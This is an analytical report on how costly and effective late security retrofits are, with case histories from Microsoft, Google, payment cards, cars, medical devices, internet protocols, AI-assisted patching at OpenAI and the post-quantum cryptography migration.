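These measurements cover faults of every kind, and research on the cost of fixing security flaws is scarce. In an early attempt, Soo Hoo, Sudbury and Jaquith of the security consultancy @stake estimated the return on building security in early. Berinato reports in *Finally, a Real Return on Security Spending* that the team spent 18 months gathering more than 500 entries from nearly 100 companies. The team found little earlier research to build on, so it assumed that security flaws are no different from other faults. It then used a ratio from a 1981 study, in which a dollar spent on fixing a fault during design saves $99 compared with fixing it during implementation.

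The team concluded that earlier security work brings a higher return, but this follows largely from the ratio it borrowed, which would make almost any early spending look wise. That ratio is also higher than Boehm's. In the list that Menzies and colleagues checked, his figures for correcting a requirements fault only double, from 5 during design to 10 during coding. Heitzenrater and Simpson later cited anecdotal evidence that companies hesitate to adopt secure development because nobody can show the return.

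Treating security flaws like other faults is partly reasonable. Nichols and colleagues made a similar assumption, and cited research that attributed 64 percent of the entries in a US database of vulnerabilities to programming errors. Adding a missing length check takes the same few lines of code whether or not an attacker could have exploited its absence. But an attacker who finds a fault has reason to keep quiet and use it, while ordinary users who run into one tend to complain.

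### What effort per fix leaves out

*State of Software Security 2025*, by the security company Veracode, reports that the average time to fix a security flaw rose from 59 days in the first edition to 171 in the tenth and 252 in the fifteenth. These figures count calendar days, so a flaw that takes an hour to repair would spend almost all of the 252 days waiting for someone to deal with it. Part of the increase may reflect a change in the mix of software, since Veracode's sample grew from about 1,600 applications to nearly half a million.

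Attackers can use a flaw until it is repaired, and MITRE warns that repair may be impossible once they have. Averages and medians can hide this risk, because a few faults cause most of the harm. Boehm and Basili mention nine large IBM products in which 0.3 percent of the faults caused about 90 percent of the downtime.

The owner also has to install the repair on every copy. This can be quick for an online service. According to Menzies and colleagues, Facebook sent out a new version of its software every day, and each release took 30 minutes. Jones points out that if a device has no suitable connection, customers may have to send it back or wait for a technician. McConnell recalls two American space missions that failed in 1999 because of software errors that nobody could correct in flight, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. An AI company can update its own servers within hours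 but cannot update a model that outsiders have downloaded.

Logs of individual faults also contain little information about redesign. Developers log a fault when they correct something specific, such as a missing check. If the system has no single place where the check could go, they have to rearrange the system first, which is a separate project. In the example that the US Air Force's panel gave in 1972, each security repair took roughly two or three person-weeks. Adding authorisation checks to the X server took about two years. A manager who budgeted for such work from medians of 10 or 20 minutes would greatly underestimate the time needed.

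### Repair with AI

AI tools may make late repair cheaper still, because they can read large amounts of old code, look for flaws and write corrections. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman describes asking ChatGPT to check his personal website. In about 15 minutes it found 13 problems, including an outdated code library and settings that allowed outsiders to forge email from him. It then spent an hour fixing them, partly by clicking through his web provider's control panel. The site is simple, with fixed pages, so there was little for the changes to break.

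OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a company-wide security sprint in 2026, held after the company's newer models found flaws in systems already in use. More than 250 people worked across over 100 service areas, and they closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote the patches. The company is now turning the sprint into a permanent operation called the Defense Factory. AI agents list the company's systems, search them for flaws, try to reproduce each flaw on a running copy and identify the team responsible. They then prepare fixes, and people review the important ones.

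OpenAI published these rates:

| What OpenAI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Findings that duplicated other findings | 37% |
| Findings that agents reproduced on a running system | 19.5% |
| False positives after that test | 0.81% |
| Accepted assignments of a finding to a team | 90.6% |
| Fixes that engineers rolled back | 0.53% |

Reports of possible flaws were evidently easier to produce than to sort. More than a third were duplicates, and agents reproduced only about one in five. The reports they did not reproduce were not necessarily false, because some tests failed when the copy of the system lacked a component or had the wrong settings. Engineers withdrew only about one patch in 190, which suggests that the patches seldom caused serious trouble, although some may not have fixed the flaws they targeted.

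Follow-up checks also found that some fixes engineers had accepted into the shared code were not yet running on the company's machines. An attacker can still exploit a flaw on any machine that runs the old code. OpenAI expanded its checks on deployed fixes, but it did not let the system reopen cases automatically while the company worked out how to allow for deployment delays. Installing fixes was therefore a problem even for a company that controls its own servers.

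OpenAI sells the tools it used, and the page that reports these figures also promotes those tools. The page gives no total for flaws or working hours, and does not compare the cost of the repairs with what they would have cost earlier. The sprint was probably expensive, since OpenAI gave it priority over everything except critical business operations. If 250 people spent a week on it, that is about five person-years of work. Records from open-source maintainers would be a better test, because many of them receive reports from several AI tools and don't sell any themselves.

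Hasty repairs can also do damage. Even at OpenAI's low failure rate, a company that installs 10,000 fixes will have to withdraw about 53 of them. Careful testing and gradual installation reduce the danger, but they leave the flaws open for longer.

Easier repair does not make it safe to wait, because attackers can use the same tools. Brockman wrote that models anyone can download were only a few months behind the best ones at hacking. An old flaw that might once have gone unnoticed for years may now be found within weeks. That would make a 252-day repair queue more dangerous, even if each repair takes less work.

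### Which layers cheap repair reaches

Of the six layers of protection, the correction of single flaws is the easiest to do late. Before release, engineers correct most flaws within minutes or hours, whether they find them early or late, and AI tools shorten the search for flaws in older systems. Default settings can be nearly as easy to change. Brockman's agent changed several within an hour, although a company also has to deal with everyone who relied on the old settings.

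Boehm's claim may still hold for architecture. Menzies and colleagues give the example of an aircraft carrier, whose basic design may be too expensive to change later, though teams can keep revising the smaller programs that run within it. They also cite Walker Royce's account of a missile defence system with a million lines of code. Changes to its design took about twice as much effort as changes to its code and tests, and the effort for code and test changes rose only slowly as the project went on. Boehm attributed this to the team's early work on the riskiest parts of the architecture. Boehm and Basili similarly argue that good architecture confines most fixes to small, separate modules. If they are right, small faults take little effort to fix late partly because the team planned the structure well at the start.

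AI may also make structural changes cheaper. Brockman writes that OpenAI uses its models to find accounts with more access than they need, which could speed up reviews of a company's access grants. He also expects AI to write mathematical proofs that verify software people could not practically verify themselves. OpenAI still invests separately in secure architecture, least privilege and isolated networks.

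Faster patching helps much less with the other layers. It cannot add a missing circuit to a chip, stop researchers from discussing unpublished methods in an open chat, or retrieve model weights that someone has already copied.

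## Case histories: Microsoft and Google rebuild their security

Microsoft and Google both had to change their architecture and their staff's habits while huge numbers of people used their products. Microsoft overhauled its security in 2002 and started another overhaul in 2023. Google spent most of the 2010s learning to operate without a trusted internal network.

### Microsoft's first attempt

In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread across the internet through flaws in Microsoft's software, including its web server. Worms are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Microsoft had released a patch for Code Red's flaw about a month before the worm appeared, but many people had not installed it.

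In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder and chairman, emailed all the company's employees to launch an initiative called Trustworthy Computing. When staff had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security". The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major hacks for the US government, quotes the email at length in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

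Microsoft then halted development of its core software, as the technology site Thurrott recalled in *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*. Whole product teams took security training, reviewed their code and tried to break it. Lipner and Howard (2005), who both worked on security at Microsoft, describe these "security pushes" in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*. The next server version of Windows was already in beta testing, so its team had to fit work that belonged at every stage of the project into a short period. The pushes disrupted plans, staffing and schedules. Lipner and Howard thought the pushes would have been much harder without active support from top management.

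Microsoft turned this emergency work into a standard procedure, the Security Development Lifecycle, which follows a product from planning to support:

1. **Planning.** A central security team assigns the project an adviser, who stays until release.
2. **Design.** Engineers list what an attacker might want, how they could reach it and what would stop them, an exercise called threat modelling. They also switch off by default any feature that most customers do not need.
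3. **Coding.** Engineers review the code, scan it with tools that detect common mistakes, and feed the program malformed input to see whether it fails.
4. **Beta testing.** The team holds a security push that also covers old code carried over from earlier versions.
5. **Release.** Two to six months before the software is finished, the central team reviews it independently.
6. **Support.** Engineers investigate the flaws that outsiders report, and adjust tools and training to prevent similar ones.

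By March 2005 Microsoft was making the procedure mandatory for software that handled personal or sensitive data, was meant for organisations, or connected to a network. This covered nearly everything except products such as games for very young children. Engineers on the covered products also had to take security training every year.

Lipner and Howard ranked threat modelling as the most valuable part. Like the Air Force's panel in 1972, they did not think break-in tests could make a product secure. If a test just before release found many flaws, they wrote, the team should go back to the earlier steps that had missed them.

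### What it cost and what it achieved

Lipner and Howard do not say how much money the programme cost. They call it a major investment and say that the central team had grown significantly, although it remained small compared with the engineering workforce. A training session typically took half a day, so training alone would take 5,000 working days, or more than 20 person-years, for 10,000 engineers. They believed that fewer patches and happier customers were worth more than the money and time spent, but they did not publish a calculation.

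To measure results, they counted security bulletins, the notices in which Microsoft announces a flaw and its patch. They made three comparisons:

| Product | When the security push took place | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Server 2003 | Before release, during beta testing | First year on sale, against the first year of Windows 2000 |
| SQL Server 2000 (a database) | After release, before the third service pack | 24 months before and after that service pack |
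| Exchange 2000 Server (email) | After release, before the third service pack | 18 months before and after that service pack |

Lipner and Howard report significant improvements in all three products. The figures usually quoted for Windows are 62 security bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a fall of about 60 percent. Lipner and Howard thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions, because the numbers were small and the periods were short.

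Each comparison uses periods of equal length, but other sources of error remain. One bulletin may cover several flaws, and Microsoft decides how to group them. The count also depends on how hard outsiders look for flaws, which changes from year to year. In the database and email comparisons, the later period might have had fewer bulletins anyway, because outsiders had already found many of the easier flaws. Bulletins also cover only the products that customers install, so a company can publish fewer of them while its own passwords and keys are badly protected.

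These results are better evidence that late security work can succeed than that security should be built in from the start, although people often cite them as proof of the second claim. Customers already had the database and email programs when the teams went back over them, and even Windows Server 2003 got its security push near the end of development. The work dealt mostly with individual flaws and default settings, which are the easiest things to change late.

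### The 2023 intrusion

By 2023 Microsoft was running email for governments and companies on its own servers. When a user logged in, Microsoft's identity system issued a token, or digital pass, and signed it with a secret key. The mail service checked the signature and let the holder in. Anyone who had the key could forge tokens in other people's names.

In May and June 2023, hackers used a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to get into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board linked the hackers to the Chinese government.

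The key should have stopped working by then. Microsoft had designed the login system for consumer accounts more than 20 years earlier, and its staff replaced the keys by hand. It had automated key replacement for business accounts and planned to do the same for consumer accounts, but had not yet done so. In 2021, after a manual replacement was linked to a major outage, Microsoft stopped replacing the consumer keys altogether. It had no alert to warn staff when a key was getting old.

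A consumer key also should not have opened government mailboxes. At customers' request, Microsoft had set up a single service that listed the valid keys for both kinds of account. Microsoft did not properly update the code that had to tell the keys apart, so the mail service accepted both kinds. Different Microsoft systems also used different code libraries to check tokens, which made it harder to check them correctly everywhere. Accepting the wrong kind of key was a failure of complete mediation, which Microsoft introduced while improving a finished system.

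Between June 24 and July 3, Microsoft cancelled the key, corrected the flaw and replaced its other signing keys. But when the board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key, despite investigating 46 hypotheses. Microsoft had also failed to notice the intrusion. The State Department discovered it using detailed logs that Microsoft sold as a premium feature.

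The board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". It pointed out that other large cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft had also let an engineer from a newly acquired company connect a compromised laptop to its network, and had taken six months to correct a mistaken public explanation of the theft. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed another intrusion, this one by Russian state hackers. The board advised Microsoft's leaders to consider giving new features lower priority until security had improved substantially.

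The board inferred the culture from these decisions without measuring staff attitudes. Almost any breached company can look careless in hindsight, and the board conceded that each failing might be understandable on its own. Its comparison with other cloud companies is more persuasive, because they faced similar attackers and made different choices.

### Microsoft's second attempt

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, while the review was still under way. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the effort so far at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, or about 31,000 person-years. At $200,000 per person-year, that would cost more than $6 billion, although some of this work would probably have happened anyway. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) gave the figure as 35,000 engineers.

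THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025) reported that the initiative had 28 objectives. More than two and a half years after Microsoft announced the initiative, its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) said that three objectives had reached their target, three were close and twelve had made significant progress. If the total is still 28, ten objectives are in none of these groups.

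Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) gives more detail:

- Logins that resist phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords) cover 99.97 percent of pairings of a user and a device.
- Engineers have removed public access from more than 732,000 resources.
- They have shut down 1.4 million unused apps.
- Default settings stop 83 percent of the automated systems that build software from fetching components from unapproved sources.

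These are Microsoft's own figures, and they measure work done rather than attacks prevented. They still show roughly how much security debt a large company can build up. An attacker could have exploited any of the unused apps, and an engineer had to investigate each one before switching it off, as with the needless access grants in the start-up example.

Thurrott's writer believed that Microsoft was sincere, but rejected the company's claim that the initiative was the largest effort of its kind in history. He noted that the initiative, unlike Trustworthy Computing, had not stopped work on the core products.

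### Why the first overhaul did not last

According to the review board, Microsoft "drifted away" from the priorities in Gates's email. The decision about the keys fits this explanation, since Microsoft chose to avoid outages rather than replace old keys. That choice is understandable because customers notice an outage at once, while an old key does no harm until someone steals it. Employees who joined after 2002 also had not lived through the worms or the halt to development.

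Drift is probably only part of the explanation. Gates had asked for security in every kind of software, including online services, but the procedure that Lipner and Howard described was for developing products for release. Its six steps do not cover routine maintenance such as replacing the keys of a running service, so a product team could follow every step while the login system kept using a key from 2016.

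The threat had changed as well. In 2002 Microsoft was mainly worried about flaws in programs on customers' machines. Once it held customers' data, Microsoft's own keys and staff accounts became much more valuable to spies. This only partly excuses the company, because state hackers had been attacking login systems since at least 2009, and the board found that the other major cloud companies had responded by redesigning theirs.

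If this account is right, a company must keep maintaining its security culture after rebuilding it. Parts of Microsoft's first overhaul could survive staff changes because the company had made them part of its release procedure. Other habits depended on managers continuing to care about them. Microsoft now says it has learned to check its protections continuously instead of auditing them periodically.

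### Google stops trusting its own network

In January 2010 Google disclosed that hackers had stolen some of its intellectual property and got into targeted Gmail accounts. The attack was part of a campaign from China, later called Operation Aurora, that hit more than two dozen companies. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the industry links the campaign to the group that broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023.

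Where it could, Google began to record issued credentials in a database, so that a forged one would have no matching entry, and to replace keys automatically. The board judged that measures like these would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the theft of email from Microsoft's customers.

Google's larger project, BeyondCorp, changed how its employees reach internal systems. Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, compare the usual arrangement to a medieval castle, with strong walls and a guarded gate but few checks on anyone inside. Google decided to treat its office network as though it were as dangerous as the public internet. Suppose that an engineer in a café opens the company's tool for reviewing code:

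1. The request goes to a gateway in front of the tool, and the laptop presents a certificate that identifies it.
2. The engineer logs in with a password and a second proof of identity.
3. The gateway checks that the engineer belongs to a group allowed to use the tool, that Google manages the laptop, and that both have a high enough trust rating. A laptop that is missing security updates gets a lower rating.
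4. The gateway repeats these checks for every further request.

The engineer would go through the same checks at a desk in Google's headquarters. A thief who gets onto the office network therefore gains little.

Google's rebuild was much easier because the company had long preferred internal tools that run in a web browser, so one kind of gateway could protect most of them. *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) explains that other programs needed special treatment. Some design software, for example, relied on shared file servers that lacked strong encryption. A company with many such programs would have more to rebuild.

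### How long Google took

Google says the programme began in 2011. By December 2014 most kinds of work were ready for the new system, and the company was moving its staff to it. Peck and colleagues write that the first layer, which identifies each device when it joins the network, took years to install, and that assigning devices to networks by trust rating took several more. Progress sped up once the browser tools were behind the gateway, and an automatic process then moved over half the company's machines within a year.

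Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams (2019) wrote in *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* that most of the basics had taken several years and that Google was still refining the system. The company then had several hundred thousand staff devices, according to Google (2019).

Much of the delay came from finding out what Google owned. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes combining records from more than 15 sources that often identified the same machine differently. One database might list a laptop's serial number and another only its hard drive's. Technicians also swapped parts between machines, and people made typing errors. Mistakes in a tiny fraction of the records could have locked hundreds or thousands of employees out of their tools. The team also discovered services still running that Google had supposedly shut down.

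It is unclear how much of the project was a response to the intrusion. The board lists it among the changes Google made after the attack, but Tishbi and colleagues do not mention the attack. They write that employees wanted to work from home and on phones, and that more of the company's services were moving to outside clouds. Under the new system, most staff no longer needed a VPN, an encrypted link into the office network. The project probably won support inside the company more easily for this reason than a purely restrictive measure would have.

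### Help for staff whose work broke

Google built a new, restricted network alongside the old one and moved devices onto it gradually. Before moving a device, it installed a monitor that recorded which traffic the new network would have blocked. If more than 99.9 percent of the traffic would have passed for 30 days, the device became a candidate for the move. Above 99.99 percent, the monitor started blocking the traffic that the new network would not allow, though the user could switch the blocking off. After 30 successful days of blocking, the device was ready to move. For a laptop that made 10,000 connections a month, the first threshold would allow at most nine disallowed connections and the second none.

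Employees who relied on programs that could not work on the new network could request a temporary exemption, and people with urgent deadlines could postpone their move. Osborn and colleagues report that every exception for a service had a named owner and an expiry date. This put the pressure on whoever ran the outdated service, while its users could keep working. For programs that were especially hard to convert, engineers built encrypted tunnels that applied the same checks.

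Google also trained local technicians to help people whose tools had stopped working. *BeyondCorp 5* (Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes a website where employees could find out why the gateway had denied them access and how to fix the problem. The gateway was sending out about 12 million refusal pages a day, far too many for support staff to explain. New recruits kept asking for VPN access they didn't need until Google covered the subject in their orientation.

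The share of support requests caused by the project fell from 0.8 percent to 0.3 percent. Peck and colleagues add that the project caused 30 percent fewer support problems than similar large changes at Google, and they roughly estimate that the time saved on remote access easily outweighed the cost of the whole project. Although they worked on the project and Google sells products based on it, their account makes it plausible that a company can retrofit its architecture without halting work, if it is willing to spend years on it.

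### What the two companies have in common

Each company acted after an embarrassing public attack, although Google also had other motives. Both had support from senior leadership, which their engineers considered essential because the work affected teams with other priorities. Microsoft took many engineers off product work, as OpenAI did more briefly for its 2026 sprint. Google assembled a team from across the company under one director, but its engineers do not describe a general halt to product development.

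These similarities do not prove that shocks or executive support cause an overhaul to succeed. Companies rarely publish articles about their failed overhauls, and Microsoft cannot be compared with an otherwise identical company that skipped the work. Microsoft and Google could also afford years of effort, so their experience is little evidence of whether a start-up short of money could do the same.

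Neither company started early, so the two histories don't show how much an early start would have saved. They are most useful for comparing a late start with an even later one. Google began rebuilding soon after the 2009 attacks, while Microsoft left an old login system in place until hackers exploited it 14 years later. Google's approach looks better, but the companies differed in too many other ways to attribute all of its apparent advantage to timing.

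An AI developer with 1,000 employees could not spend 31,000 person-years on security, but it would also have far fewer devices, accounts and forgotten services to sort out.

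## Case histories: payment cards, cars, medical devices and internet protocols

Microsoft and Google mostly had to change their own machines and services. By the time banks, carmakers and medical device makers needed to protect their products better, millions of people already had them, and nobody owns the internet as a whole. Engineers call the equipment already in use the installed base. When it belongs to other people, the designers of a new protection also have to persuade, pay or compel those owners to adopt it.

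### Payment cards

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data for every purchase. A thief can copy the data onto a blank card, and a shop's terminal cannot tell the copy from the original. The chip in a chip card holds a secret key, which it uses to calculate a new code for each purchase. The cardholder's bank checks this code. A thief who records one code cannot reuse it or work out the next.

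Some countries switched to chip cards in the 2000s, often because their governments pushed for it. In the US, card networks such as Visa and Mastercard forced the change by altering who pays for fraud, under a rule announced in 2011 and 2012 that started on October 1, 2015. Before that date, if a criminal copied a card's magnetic stripe and used the copy in a shop, the bank that issued the card usually bore the loss. Afterwards, the shop bore it if the original card had a chip and the shop had no chip terminal. If both the bank and the shop had upgraded, or neither had, the bank still paid.

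The Congressional Research Service's *The EMV Chip Card Transition* estimated that the whole switch to EMV, the chip card standard, would cost $6 billion or more. Visa (2019) reported that the number of US shops accepting chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million in June 2019. By then, about eight years after the first announcement, 80 percent of storefronts accepted them. Cash machines and fuel pumps had separate deadlines (EMV Connection, *Understanding Fraud Liability for EMV Contact and Contactless Transactions in the U.S*, 2019), and the largest networks eventually gave fuel stations until April 2021.

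The effect on fraud depends on whose losses one counts. According to Visa, losses from counterfeit cards fell by 87 percent between September 2015 and March 2019 at merchants that had upgraded, and by 62 percent at all merchants. Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration*, found less encouraging results for debit cards. On networks that approve and settle a purchase in a single message, counterfeit fraud rose from 3.2 cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2015 to 4.4 cents in 2017, then fell to 1.7 cents in 2021. On networks that use two messages, the counterfeit rate did not fall, and fraud with lost or stolen cards increased. Card issuers lost less on these networks, while merchants and cardholders lost more.

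The two sets of figures cover different cards and years, so both may be right. Visa also had an interest in promoting the chip. Hayashi's results show that a retrofit can work well for one party while others end up worse off.

Banks also left the magnetic stripe on the new chip cards so that customers could still pay at old terminals, but this meant thieves could copy the stripe and use it for as long as any terminal accepted it. Mastercard plans to retire the last stripes by 2033, 22 years after the US networks began announcing the switch to chips.

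### Cars

A modern car contains dozens of small computers that exchange messages over shared wiring. The usual design dates from the 1980s and does not verify who sent a message, so the computer that controls the brakes will act on any correctly formed command. This was reasonable while an attacker had to be inside the car, but manufacturers later connected the wiring, indirectly, to the mobile internet.

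In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a reporter for *Wired* was driving it on a highway. They got in through the entertainment system's mobile connection, replaced the software on a chip that linked that system to the car's internal wiring, and sent their own commands. They cut power to the wheels on the highway and later disabled the brakes at low speed.

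Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles within days of the article, though there is no reliable public figure for the cost. The mobile carrier Sprint blocked the researchers' route on its own network, which protected the cars without their owners having to do anything. The software repair took longer to reach the cars because each owner had to install it from a USB stick mailed by the company or go to a dealer. The repair closed one way into the car but left the internal wiring unauthenticated.

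Tesla faced a similar problem a year later, when researchers at the Chinese company Tencent took control of a Model S's brakes remotely. Tesla sent a fix to its cars over the air in about ten days. It also added a check so that important parts would accept only software that Tesla had signed, a deeper change than Fiat Chrysler's. Tesla could do this quickly because it could still replace the software in cars it had sold.

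Regulators then set rules for new cars. A United Nations regulation adopted in 2020 requires manufacturers to manage hacking risks throughout a vehicle's life, from its design to its years on the road. The European Union has applied it to new models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. Porsche stopped selling the petrol version of its Macan in the EU, and Volkswagen dropped its small Up, partly because neither company thought it worthwhile to redesign an ageing model's electronics. The US has relied mainly on voluntary guidance. Neither approach does much to protect cars already sold, and the average car on American roads is more than 12 years old.

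### Medical devices

Many medical devices have weak protection on their wireless connections, and some have no way to receive new software. In June 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that a person near certain older Medtronic insulin pumps could change their settings by radio and give the wearer a dangerous dose. Medtronic knew of about 4,000 American patients using the pumps. It could not update the pumps adequately, so it offered replacements.

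Even a device that can take an update may be risky to change. In 2017 Abbott released new software for pacemakers implanted in about 465,000 Americans. Installing it took around three minutes at a clinic. Based on earlier updates, the company estimated a 0.003 percent chance that a pacemaker would stop working completely, or about 14 patients if everyone had the update. Nobody had reported an attack on one of these pacemakers, so doctors had to weigh the small known risk of updating against a risk of attack they could not measure.

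Hospitals have the same difficulty on a larger scale. In 2022 the FBI cited an estimate that 53 percent of connected medical and other smart devices in hospitals had known critical flaws, and noted that medical hardware often stays in use for 10 to 30 years. A hospital that cannot patch a scanner can put it on a separate network and monitor its traffic, much as in the 1970s the Air Force isolated computers it could not repair.

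After years of such warnings and of ransomware attacks on hospitals, Congress changed the law. Since March 2023, a company that wants to sell a new connected device has had to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing flaws, show that it can supply updates, and list the device's software components. Existing devices can stay in use, and a manufacturer has to meet the new requirements for an old product only if it changes the product enough to need new approval. Manufacturers pay to meet the requirements in new designs, and hospitals pay most of the cost of replacing old devices, but there is no good national total.

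### Routing and name lookup

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks. Under its routing protocol, first published in 1989, each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and they pass the information on. The designers included no way to check these announcements. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route to the site. The route spread abroad, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours.

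The main retrofit is a set of signed records listing which network may announce which addresses. Other networks can reject announcements that contradict a record. Internet registries began offering the records widely in 2011, and by May 2024 they covered half of the routes for the older and still most common type of address. A record protects its owner only to the extent that other networks check announcements against it. The check covers only the network where a route ends, so an attacker can still falsely claim to be on the path to that network.

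Name lookup has made less progress. The Domain Name System, designed in 1983, turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address, and an attacker who inserts a false answer can send visitors to the wrong machine. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a fast way to do this. Within months, software makers released an emergency patch that made false answers much harder to insert. The full remedy was to sign the answers digitally, a method engineers first standardised in 1997. Operators signed the top level of the system in 2010, but in the mid-2020s fewer than 5 percent of .com names had signatures, and only about a third of internet users used a lookup service that checked them.

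Signing a domain name does little for its owner until lookup services check signatures, and those services have little reason to check while few names are signed. Mistakes can also cause outages. When the messaging company Slack tried to introduce signatures in September 2021 and then withdrew them, some users could not reach it for up to a day. The software for both protocols is often free, so the burden is mainly staff time and the risk of outages, which nobody has added up.

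### Web encryption

The web's original protocol, HTTP, sends pages unencrypted, so anyone on the route can read or alter them. An encrypted version, HTTPS, has existed since the mid-1990s, but for twenty years most sites used it only for passwords and payments, if at all. SC Media's *Google to automatically block unsecure sites in Chrome starting 2026* puts the HTTPS share of Chrome traffic at 30 to 45 percent in 2015 and 95 to 99 percent in 2020.

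Web encryption spread so fast because other organisations made it easier to adopt and put pressure on sites that hadn't adopted it. An encrypted site needs a certificate, a signed file that lets a browser check the site's identity. Owners used to buy certificates and install them by hand. The internet company Cloudflare (2026) started giving them to its customers free in 2014, and the non-profit Let's Encrypt began issuing them free and automatically to anyone in 2015. Google ranked encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results, and from 2018 Chrome labelled unencrypted sites "Not secure". Switching also protected a site's visitors immediately, even if other sites hadn't switched.

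A few percent of connections still don't use HTTPS. Infobae's *Chrome utilizará conexiones HTTPS por defecto en sitios web públicos* (2025) reports that this share has hardly changed since 2020, and that Google planned for Chrome to start asking users in October 2026 before it opens an unencrypted public site. Browsers kept accepting unencrypted HTTP during the transition, so the owners of neglected sites had little reason to switch.

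### New encryption algorithms

Encrypted connections depend on public-key cryptography to let two computers agree on a secret key while others listen, and to let them check each other's identity with digital signatures. The most common methods, RSA and elliptic curves, rely on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. According to the White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), such a machine could decrypt much of today's protected data and defeat existing identity checks. Post-quantum algorithms rely on different problems. The US standards institute NIST began selecting them in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024.

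The designers of older systems chose algorithms that were sound at the time, but they often left out an easy way to replace those algorithms.

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged everyone who runs or supplies national security systems to speed up the move to post-quantum encryption immediately. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, said that AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption. The same day, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the guidance in a joint statement quoted in SunStar's *Tech sector supports US guidance on post-quantum encryption* (2026).

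On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said that each had found flaws in cryptographic methods the internet relies on while testing its unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, so correcting a program will not remove them, but the post-quantum standards do not have them. The two companies are withholding their methods and say there is no immediate threat to the public. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that US agencies also saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

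OpenAI and Anthropic had expected to take several years to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Cloudflare brought its target forward from 2029 to 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Do Not Ignore This* (2026). The US Department of War's *DoW PQC Strategy* gives the department's systems longer, until the end of 2030 to support the new algorithms and until the end of 2031 to use them, with some exceptions. In 2024 the White House estimated that federal agencies would spend about $7.1 billion on the move between 2025 and 2035, excluding national security systems.

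### Why some systems can swap algorithms quickly

Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace algorithms quickly. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it sends the server a list of the methods it supports, and the server picks one they share. Engineers can therefore add a new method without cutting off older machines. In 2022, Cloudflare switched on post-quantum encryption for all the websites it serves. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that by October 2025 this encryption covered most of the traffic from human visitors. By December 2026, 73 percent of browser connections used it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*.

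The same article puts support among origin servers, the machines that hold the websites behind Cloudflare's network, at only 18 percent. A few browser makers update their users' browsers automatically, while thousands of separate administrators manage the servers.

Signatures are harder to replace than key agreement because post-quantum signatures are much larger than current ones. Cloudflare's *Keeping the Internet fast and secure* (2025) compares a common 64-byte elliptic-curve signature with a post-quantum one of 2,420 bytes, about 38 times as long. Opening a connection involves several signatures and keys, so simply substituting the post-quantum versions would slow it noticeably. Cloudflare and Google are instead testing a new kind of certificate. The issuer signs one summary of a large batch of certificates, and each site sends a short proof that its certificate belongs to the batch.

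Regular renewal also makes a swap easier. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announced that from March 15, 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate issuers whose keys use P-256, a popular elliptic curve. Infobae's *Google Chrome dejará de confiar en estos sitios web* (2026) cites a count in which such issuers had signed 173.2 million of the 629.3 million certificates issued in November 2026. Replacing that many by hand in just over three months would be impractical. But certificates now last at most 200 days, and El Destape's *El cambio de seguridad de Chrome que podría mostrar alertas* reports that more than 99 percent of the affected ones will expire before the deadline. Most sites need only get their next renewal from a different issuer. The change is a stopgap, because Chrome will still accept issuers that use RSA or a longer elliptic curve, and neither is designed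 to resist quantum computers.

Hardware may have no such route. Many devices check a signature on their built-in software each time they start, using a key and an algorithm the maker fixed in the chip. In its advisory, quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the NSA warned that buying equipment without the new protections could "require costly hardware replacement". MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* adds that the agency wants buyers to insist on spare processing power and memory for future algorithms.

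That spare room may be useful sooner than expected, because the post-quantum standards may themselves need replacing. On November 30 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of them. The attack falls far short of breaking either standard and is unrelated to the weaknesses reported to the government.

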